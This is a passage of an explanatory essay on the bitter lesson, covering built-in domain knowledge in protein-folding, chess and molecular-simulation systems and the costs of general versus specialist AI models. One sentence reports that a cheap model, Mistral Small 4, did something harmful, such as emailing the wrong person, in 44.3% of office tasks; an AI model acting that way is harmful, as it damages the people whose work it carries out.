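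No general language model has a score in weather forecasting, so the gap between general and specialist models can't be tracked there. A developer could make the comparison possible by training a language model on atmospheric data as well as text, then scaling it up alongside a system like WeatherNext 3. Until someone does, neither the absence of general models from weather leaderboards nor their progress in other fields is evidence of whether a general model would succeed at forecasting.

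## How much human knowledge learned systems still contain

The specialist systems that lead in chess, weather forecasting and protein-structure prediction get most of their skill from training. This fits the bitter lesson's weaker prediction, shared by both readings, that learned systems replace hand-built ones. But people designed parts of these systems to suit chess, the atmosphere or proteins. If the lesson also applies inside learned systems, those parts should become unnecessary as computation grows. Some have, but the best systems still use others, and one kind has been found to matter more at larger scales.

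### What AlphaFold 2 built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Since 1994, researchers have tested ways of predicting this shape from the order of the amino acids at CASP, a contest held every two years. Entrants predict structures that nobody has published yet. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), AlphaFold 2 was substantially more accurate at CASP14 in 2020 than any earlier system.

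DeepMind's researchers built knowledge of evolution into AlphaFold 2. The system looks up similar proteins from other organisms and compares their sequences side by side, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. This comparison, called a multiple sequence alignment, is useful because when two amino acids touch, a change in one often favours a matching change in the other. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

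AlphaFold 2 also has geometry built in. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates the entry for A and C using the entries that link each of them to a third amino acid, B. If A is 5 units from B and B is 5 units from C, for instance, A can't be more than 10 units from C. The part of the network that places the amino acids in space treats all orientations alike, so it does not have to learn that a rotated protein is the same protein. Training also penalized physically impossible results, such as overlapping atoms.

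None of this specifies the shape of any particular protein, which the network had to learn from examples. AlphaFold 2 is therefore a specialised system that learns from data, but its design contains a lot of domain knowledge. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe such designs as an attempt to "hard-code our current understanding" of how structures form, and try to do without them.

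### What AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold removed

AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts from random atomic positions and removes the randomness step by step. Its developers dropped the built-in treatment of rotation and the training penalties for impossible geometry, and used a smaller part of the network to process the alignments. But they kept the alignments, the table of pairs and the triangle updates.

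SimpleFold, developed at Apple, has none of these. It consists of standard transformer blocks of the kind used to generate images, and works as follows:

1. In training, a program mixes a known structure, *x*, with random noise, *ε*, to get *x*ₜ = *t x* + (1 − *t*) *ε*, where *t* is between 0 and 1.
2. The network receives this mixture, the value of *t* and information about the amino-acid sequence, and learns to predict *x* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the structure.
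3. To fold a new protein, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until it reaches a structure.

The researchers rotated the training structures at random, so the network could learn for itself that orientation does not matter. The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shape matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

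| System | Looks up alignments | Pair table | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

Comparing SimpleFold with ESMFold is the most useful way to judge the geometric design, because both replace alignments with a protein language model, a network trained on amino-acid sequences, but only ESMFold has the pair table. SimpleFold does slightly worse than ESMFold on one test and slightly better on the other, so a large enough network with enough data seems not to need the table. AlphaFold 2, which uses alignments, clearly outperforms both on the harder test, CASP14.

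Much of the knowledge that Wang and colleagues removed from the architecture came back through the training data. The largest SimpleFold model was trained on about nine million structures, of which only about 160,000 (less than 2%) came from experiments. Most of the rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. SimpleFold therefore shows that a plain network can absorb the knowledge in more elaborate ones, but not that it could have learned as much from the experiments alone.

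Scaling SimpleFold from 100 million to 3 billion parameters closed nearly half of its gap to AlphaFold 2 on CASP14, but the gains diminished. The last step, from 1.6 billion to 3 billion, added only 0.008 to the score, even though the larger model was also trained on more than four times as many structures. The experiment did not include larger versions of AlphaFold 2, whose built-in knowledge might also have become more useful with size.

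### The leading protein systems in 2026

Alignments have been the hardest part to replace. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on 155 pieces of protein from CASP16 in *Calpha*. A system called OpenDDE scored 0.872 with alignments and only 0.368 without them. That drop exaggerates the value of alignments, because OpenDDE's developers trained it to rely on them. ESMFold, which was designed to work without alignments, scored 0.762, and SimpleFold scored 0.704. OpenDDE's database of sequences also had no date limit, which may have helped it.

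An alignment combines the assumption that related proteins have similar shapes with information, the related sequences themselves. Making a network larger doesn't let it work out sequences it has never seen. A protein language model can learn some of this information in training and store it in its parameters, instead of looking it up. These models keep growing, and Biohub (2026) says the one behind its new system, ESMFold2, trained on about 2.8 billion sequences.

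OpenDDE is the strongest open system on its developers' own tests, which concentrate on how antibodies attach to their targets. The OpenDDE team at Aureka reports in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) that the system's predictions were acceptable for 66.4% of the attachments in a set of recent structures, against 51.0% for ESMFold2. The team made the part of AlphaFold 3 that handles pairs three times as wide, which took about nine times as much computation. It also added a training term that favours surfaces whose shapes fit together. The results don't show how much the extra computation and this domain knowledge each contributed. The team says OpenDDE is about as accurate as IsoDDE, a closed system for drug discovery, but its comparison across training budgets shows IsoDDE ahead.

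毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that EnsembleFold took first place in several categories at CASP17, including the overall score for single proteins. EnsembleFold gathers additional evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of the structures they produce. The article relies on the winning team's account, but CASP is a blind test. EnsembleFold's design resembles SimpleFold much less than it resembles the combined systems that Sutton expects to lose. Six years after AlphaFold 2, teams can still win by adding steps they designed themselves.

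### Whether general models can fold proteins

General language models do not yet compete with these systems when working alone. Liu and colleagues asked four of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to write out atomic coordinates for 180 proteins without using tools. Their average scores on the three groups ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, while a random-walk chain scored about 0.14. ESMFold scored between 0.750 and 0.902 on the same groups. Probably nobody had trained the language models for this task, so the result is weak evidence of what training could achieve.

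Liu and colleagues then tried to train a general model to predict protein structures. In their system, Calpha, the language model Qwen3.5-9B processes the features that a protein language model has computed for each amino acid, and passes the result to SimpleFold's network, which produces the structure. Calpha scored 0.635 on the CASP16 proteins, while a similar system without Qwen scored 0.682. The two systems also differed in other ways, including how long they were trained, but there is no sign so far that Qwen's training on ordinary text improves its predictions. The protein training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a set of general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%.

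Agents that can write and run programs do better. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested them on predicting complete structures. According to a machine-written summary on the paper's page, they do reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without it. If the summary is accurate, general agents need the same evolutionary information as specialised systems.

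### Chess engines

Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of expert knowledge and a fast search that examined up to about 200 million positions per second. Some of that knowledge came from experts who had studied the games its predecessors lost. Nielsen guesses that a system like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997. If so, building in expert knowledge was the right choice at the time and became the wrong one later, as Sutton's argument predicts.

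Stockfish went through this change within a single program. For years it combined fast search with a hand-written formula for judging positions, based on factors such as king safety, which people had spent years improving. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to judge positions, but at first kept the formula for some lopsided ones. They removed the formula in version 16.1, released in February 2024, because the network had made it unnecessary.

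*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* nevertheless presents Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish's network was hundreds of times smaller than the best one in Leela Chess Zero, which, like AlphaZero, had learned chess by playing itself. Yet Stockfish overtook Leela, and it can run on a phone. This is a good argument against always building a bigger network, but not against using more computation. A small network evaluates each position faster, so the program can search many more of them, and search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends.

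The better evidence for the essay's view is that people still write the rules for Stockfish's search. For example, Stockfish sometimes skips its own turn in the search, so that the opponent moves twice in a row. If Stockfish's position would still be good enough, it stops searching that line. This rule saves a great deal of time, and it works because an extra move is almost always an advantage in chess. Stockfish therefore still uses some human knowledge of where to search, though no longer of what makes a position good. Perhaps a learned search will replace that too, but it would have to be fast enough to be worth running millions of times a second.

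### Symmetry in physical simulation

The strongest evidence against dropping built-in knowledge comes from simulating molecules. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A network's architecture can guarantee that its predictions follow this rule, or the network can learn the rule from examples.

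Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and measured how the error, *L*, fell with training compute, *C*. For each kind, the results fitted a formula:

*L* = *F* · *C*^−γ

The constant *F* sets the error at a given starting point, and γ determines how quickly the error falls. The last column of the table follows from γ.

| Network | How it handles rotation | γ | Error left after ten times the compute |
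|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Learns it from examples | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Uses arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

Built-in knowledge seems to change γ here, so the multiple of compute it is worth grows with the budget. The usual argument for the bitter lesson assumes a fixed multiple, which cheaper computers eventually supply. The multiple would be fixed if the knowledge changed only *F*. By these formulas, the plain network would need about seven times as much compute to match eSEN at 10¹⁵ calculations. If eSEN had a hundred times that budget, the plain network would need more than 30,000 times as much. The second figure extends the plain network's curve far beyond anything Ngo and Ravanbakhsh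 tested, so it indicates the direction of the trend but is not a reliable estimate.

The researchers also tried to teach symmetry to the plain network by penalizing predictions that changed incorrectly under rotation. This took about six times as much compute for each example and left γ unchanged. Some architectures with built-in symmetry run less efficiently on ordinary chips, but the ranking was the same when they measured training time instead of the number of calculations.

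This result may not generalize far, because every model had to fit on a single chip and the four networks differed in more than their treatment of rotation. The plain network was also not a transformer, because transformers trained unstably in these tests. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite earlier work by Brehmer and colleagues, in which networks without built-in symmetry did as well as networks with it, given enough compute and rotated examples. AlphaFold 3 also succeeds without built-in symmetry. The best explanation for the difference may be that predicting forces requires much greater precision than predicting a protein's overall shape, but nobody has tested this directly.

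Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who wrote the 2025 essay *The Bittersweet Lesson*, making a similar point about his own field. Cranmer says some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles such as quarks interact, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but solvable with built-in symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This would explain why built-in symmetries have lasted longer than built-in chess advice. A network can improve on a chess expert's advice because it is only roughly right, whereas the effect of rotating a molecule is exact.

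### Brooks's reply to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that convolutional networks recognize an object anywhere in an image because people designed them to, and argued that making a network learn this would take far more resources. People also have to design the network and collect its data. In his view, learning still relied on human ingenuity, though used in different places, and a fair comparison would count all the resources each approach needs.

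Sutton partly anticipated this in his essay, where he accepts that vision networks keep convolution and a few similar assumptions. He argued that they contain far less human knowledge than the programs they replaced, and Brooks's example doesn't contradict that. SimpleFold also supports Sutton, because its network learned about rotation from examples and still predicts protein structures well. But Brooks has the stronger case on compute in at least one field, where Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that learning the symmetry took much more compute and that this disadvantage grew with scale.

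Rezaee concluded, much as Brooks did, that specialization is "relocated rather than eliminated". Protein researchers, for example, first tried models that read only sequences, then added structural information when those models fell short. However, such cases show what helped at the model sizes people tried, and a larger sequence model might not need the added information.

### Rewards and training data for language models

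In language models, people can put their knowledge into rewards and training data instead of the architecture. In *Ring-Zero*, only the smaller of the two models needed a hand-designed reward to make it structure its answers and check its work. This is a small example of scale replacing human guidance on how to reason. The larger model, with a trillion parameters, also scored 89% on a 2024 mathematics contest after 3,600 training steps, while the smaller one scored 72% after 5,200.

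The people who trained the larger model still made many choices for it. According to *Ring-Zero*, they rewarded it for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. In tests on the smaller model, a looser version of this rule led it to write endless garbled text after its answer. They gradually raised the larger model's response limit from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, and gave it harder problems as it improved. Later they had it pick out its shortest correct solutions and trained a fresh copy on those. These choices draw on knowledge about training rather than about how to solve equations, and much of that knowledge would probably be useful in other subjects too.

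Learned systems get their knowledge of particular subjects through data. In *Large Language Models Are General but Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning, points out that laboratories prepare data and practice environments one area at a time, sometimes for a single programming language. He thinks a future breakthrough could make this less piecemeal, but expects years of such work either way.

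Ng's account and *Ring-Zero* are compatible. A larger model may need less guidance on how to reach an answer but still depend on people to decide which problems it is trained on and what counts as a good answer. Defining a good answer is easy where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics. In medicine or law, writing a good reward may take almost as much expertise as writing rules once did, though the model can then find methods that the experts never described.

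### Which knowledge scale replaces

Scale has been best at replacing people's ideas about how to solve a problem, such as Stockfish's formula for judging positions or the instruction to check one's work. These ideas are approximate, and a system with enough examples can find better ones. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates may also belong in this group. The geometry behind them is exact, but researchers decided that the network should process it through triangles.

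Human knowledge lasts longer in learned systems when it supplies something that training does not. Related protein sequences contain facts about evolution that a network must get from some source. A reward specifies what people want, which a system cannot discover through more computation alone. The case for building in exact symmetries is less clear, because a network can learn them from examples. The choice depends on how much precision the task needs and how much training the network would need to learn the symmetries.

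This makes the weaker prediction mostly right about narrow systems, as long as "learned" does not mean free of human design. The prediction also has a limit where people understand a problem completely, because a learned approximation can improve on an exact method only in speed. Nielsen points out that nobody trains a neural network to be a pocket calculator, and that mathematical insight has done more than faster computers to speed up the factoring of large numbers.

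## What it costs to use one broad model or many narrow ones

Low running costs can keep a narrow system in use long after a general model matches it. A general model can also replace a narrow system that performs better but is too expensive to build or too awkward to use.

### How to compare the costs

If a set of narrow systems and one broad model provide the same services equally well, people will tend to adopt whichever option takes less overall, counting both the money to build and run it and the effort to use it.

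A general model is easier to use. A programmer who relies on specialists has to learn one input format for translation and another for summarizing documents, whereas a general model takes both requests in ordinary language. Garfinkel added that a general system may also be cheaper for someone who doesn't know which tasks will come up. Several systems working on one job also need to be coordinated. An automated development process like Drexler's might eventually create and coordinate narrow systems so quickly that these drawbacks hardly mattered, but Garfinkel was unsure whether to expect that.

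### An invented example

Imagine a company that wants to sort customer messages by subject. All the prices here are invented, and both systems sort equally well. Building a specialist costs $2 million, mostly for labour and labelled data, and each use then costs $0.0005. Adapting an existing general model costs $20,000, and each use costs $0.01. If *F* is the cost of setting up a system and *c* is the cost of each use, the two options cost the same after *n* uses:

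*n* = (*F*_specialist − *F*_general) / (*c*_general − *c*_specialist) = $1,980,000 / $0.0095 ≈ 208 million

A company that receives a million messages a day would reach that number in seven months, after which the specialist would be cheaper. One that receives 10,000 a day would take 57 years, so it should use the general model.

A company that already owns the specialist should keep it even if the general model has caught up, at least until the specialist needs expensive retraining. The $2 million is already spent, and switching would cost another $20,000 and make each use twenty times as expensive.

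A company with few messages, on the other hand, may reject a more accurate specialist. Suppose the specialist sorts 95% of messages correctly and the general model 93%. Over a million messages, the specialist gets 20,000 more right but costs about $1.97 million more. That is about $99 for each extra correct answer, which few companies would pay to sort a message.

Cheaper computation can move the break-even point in either direction:

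| Change from the original example | Uses after which the specialist is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 208 million |
| Both systems' running costs fall tenfold | 2.1 billion |
| All running and set-up costs fall tenfold | 208 million |
| Only set-up costs fall tenfold | 21 million |
| Only the specialist's running cost falls tenfold | 199 million |

If running costs fall while labour and data costs stay the same, each use of the specialist saves less money, so it takes more uses to recover the cost of building it. Cheaper computation favours specialists if it mainly reduces the cost of building them, for example by letting a computer generate and label training data that people used to prepare. Cheaper computation also helps specialists slightly if developers of general models spend the savings on larger models and keep the price per use the same. If lower prices led the company to sort more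 than ten times as many messages, it would recover the cost of building the specialist sooner than before, even though that would take more uses.

Which option will be cheaper therefore depends on how much of each option's cost is computation and how much people use the system. Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper is not enough to determine this.

### What small specialists save

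In practice, specialist models are cheaper to run largely because they are small. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues, argues that AI agents mostly use language models for a few repetitive tasks that small models can do well. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, Belcak and colleagues estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. The larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters, so size explains most of the saving. Belcak and colleagues also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three agent programs send to large ones. Specialization contributes to the saving indirectly, by making a small model good enough for the job.

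Small models can be both cheap and general. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes an agent that uses small general models to carry out tasks on many kinds of website, for an estimated $0.03 per task. Large models can also reduce computation by using only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, or about 3%, for each token.

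The price of a general model therefore depends heavily on which one the user chooses. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks and found that the cost per task varied about a hundredfold. If the general model in the invented example cost $0.001 per use instead of $0.01, the specialist would have to be used about 4 billion times to recover its cost. But a cheap model may not be good enough. Mistral Small 4 cost $0.006 per task, completed only 38.3% of the tasks, and did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 44.3%.

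### Fara-7B and GPT-5

*Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) compared a small specialist with agents based on larger models. The specialist, Microsoft's Fara-7B model, has 7 billion parameters and uses websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. On WebVoyager, a test of tasks on live websites, it cost $0.025 per task and had a 73.5% success rate. An agent based on GPT-5 cost $0.316 per task and had a 91.1% success rate. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $0.03 per completed task for Fara-7B and $0.35 for the GPT-5 agent.

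A user who needs a particular flight booked may care less about that tenfold saving than about the 26.5% of tasks Fara-7B fails. On three other tests, it succeeded 22 to 24 percentage points less often than the GPT-5 agent. A user could try Fara-7B first and send only its failures to GPT-5. This would cost an average of about 11 cents per task if a program could recognize every failure for free. The actual cost would probably be higher, since the tasks Fara-7B fails are likely to be harder and take GPT-5 longer.

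Fara-7B also depended on general models. Awadallah and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for text and images, and trained it on 145,000 recorded attempts by agents that ran on general language models. Each recording cost about $1. The saving of $0.291 per task would cover the recordings' cost after about half a million tasks, not counting the researchers' time or the training.

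### Small agents for individual applications

A year later, specializing a model could be much cheaper. Kim, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Learn from Weaknesses*, trained a small computer-use agent separately for each of eight desktop applications and system tools. For each one, their method works as follows:

1. A person writes ten simple tasks, such as editing an image.
2. The small agent and a larger one, called the teacher, both attempt the tasks, and the general model GPT-5-mini judges the results.
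3. GPT-5-mini summarizes what the small agent got wrong on tasks where the teacher succeeded. It then writes new tasks, some aimed at those weaknesses and others at features the agents haven't tried.
4. After five rounds, training makes the small agent more likely to choose the teacher's action at steps where the two disagreed.

The training leaves the small agent's original parameters unchanged and adjusts only an adapter, a much smaller set of added parameters. A user can therefore keep one copy of the agent and switch adapters when moving from a spreadsheet to an image editor. The table gives success rates on OSWorld, a test of computer use.

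| System | Gimp (image editor) | VS Code (code editor) | Calc (spreadsheet) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B, the small agent before specialization | 66.2% | 51.3% | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B with a separate adapter for each application | 82.1% | 72.5% | 41.1% | 62.2% |
| EvoCUA-32B, the teacher | 76.3% | 65.2% | 51.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model | 69.2% | 72.7% | 74.5% | 76.7% |
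| Kimi K2.6, a general model | 73.1% | 91.3% | 80.9% | 79.5% |

The specialized agent beat both general models at image editing but was far behind them at spreadsheets. Each adapter took less than five hours to train on one chip, and a person needed less than two hours to prepare the tasks. Some adapters were trained on only a few dozen recordings. If such a specialist cost $500 more to set up than a general model and saved $0.0095 per use, it would pay for itself after about 53,000 uses, compared with 208 million in the original example. The $500 is an invented figure, used to illustrate how far the break-even point can fall when developers adapt an existing model instead of building a specialist from scratch.

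Training on an application's own tasks helped, but a separate adapter for each application may not be necessary. Training a single adapter on the recordings from all eight applications would test this. If it did equally well, the gains would come from the extra training rather than from each adapter's narrow focus.

Success on these tasks may also be a poor predictor of success on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that leading agents, which complete 79% to 83% of the original OSWorld tasks, succeed about a tenth as often on its new, longer ones. It also finds that the number of tokens needed for each further percentage point rises steeply as an agent approaches its best score. So the cheapest way to do a job acceptably may be very different from the cheapest way to do it as well as possible.

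### Specialized versions of general models

Some laboratories that sell general models also offer specialized versions. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery that outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a public test of biology research skills. OpenAI later updated the model and compared it with GPT-5.5. The table gives the scores from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

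| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Tokens GPT-Rosalind saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| Help with laboratory procedures | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and the advantage is small in two of the three. A new general model could easily overtake it. The saving in tokens might matter more to a customer than an extra point of accuracy, but only if the two models have similar prices per token, because using 31% fewer tokens would save nothing if each token cost 45% more.

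Apart from cost and accuracy, OpenAI has a safety reason to keep GPT-Rosalind separate. It wants to give scientists advanced biological skills while limiting the risk of misuse, so it offers the model only to organizations that pass a review. A specialized version lets a company restrict some skills without restricting its general model to the same customers. OpenAI might still have wanted two products even if GPT-5.5 had matched GPT-Rosalind on every test.

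### General models trained by specialists

Developers also use specialists to improve general models through distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Gato learned from specialists this way in 2022, though it often did much worse than they had.

DeepSeek had more success with a language model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company trained separate copies of one pretrained model for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, three kinds of agent task, writing and question answering. These specialists then generated training data for the final general model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on this data were only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively removed the difference.

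This is some evidence that one broad model can match a group of specialists, but DeepSeek gives no scores for the individual specialists. The general model also had additional training after learning from them, which might have improved the specialists too. DeepSeek still made a specialized version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, trained only on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek says Speciale outperformed GPT-5, while the general version roughly matched it. However, DeepSeek also penalized Speciale less for long answers, so its advantage may have come partly from using more computation on each problem.

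*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a more direct way to combine specialists. The student writes its own answer to a problem, and the training program compares the probabilities that the student and a teacher give to each possible next token. Training tries to minimize this sum:

*L* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *D*(π ‖ πᵢ)

π is the student's probabilities, πᵢ is those of teacher *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to that teacher. *D* measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. It is zero when they are identical and large when the student assigns a high probability to a token to which the teacher assigns a very low one. The student learns from the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and from the programming specialist on programming problems. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and says this method largely avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers merge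 specialists' parameters or train one model on all the tasks together.

Other developers use similar methods. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains four specialists from one model and then combines them into another model. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-Omni learned from specialists in different domains.

Large general models can also be distilled into small specialised ones, as Fara-7B and Nvidia's programming specialist show. In *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025), researchers used large general models to write training examples for a small model that answers questions about shipping. They estimate that using the small model instead of large ones would cut the annual cost from $2.19 million to $8,400. The small model was 75% accurate, so whether the saving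 is worthwhile depends on how serious its mistakes are.

### Different winners at different stages

The two predictions can therefore both be right about the same model at different times. DeepSeek began with broad training, which produced a better starting point than it could have afforded to build for each subject. It then trained specialists, which for a while were its best models in their domains. Finally, it combined their skills in one general model, which other developers could use to train their own small specialists.

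The last step made economic sense for DeepSeek because its specialists were as large as the general model. Each would have cost about as much per token to run, and DeepSeek would have had to serve several large models instead of one. Once the general model performed almost as well, users had little reason to choose the specialists. A specialist like Fara-7B can stay useful for longer because it is much smaller than the models it competes with.

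But even a small specialist can be less efficient than a general model that is already running. Before a chatbot replies, it may need to decide whether to search the web and what to search for. Developers usually give these jobs to a separate small model, which has to process the whole conversation again. In DeepSeek-V4, the general model does them itself and reuses the calculations it has already made for its reply. According to DeepSeek, this makes the chatbot respond sooner and saves engineers from maintaining another model. The small model would use less computation if both models started from scratch, but here the general model has already done most of its work.
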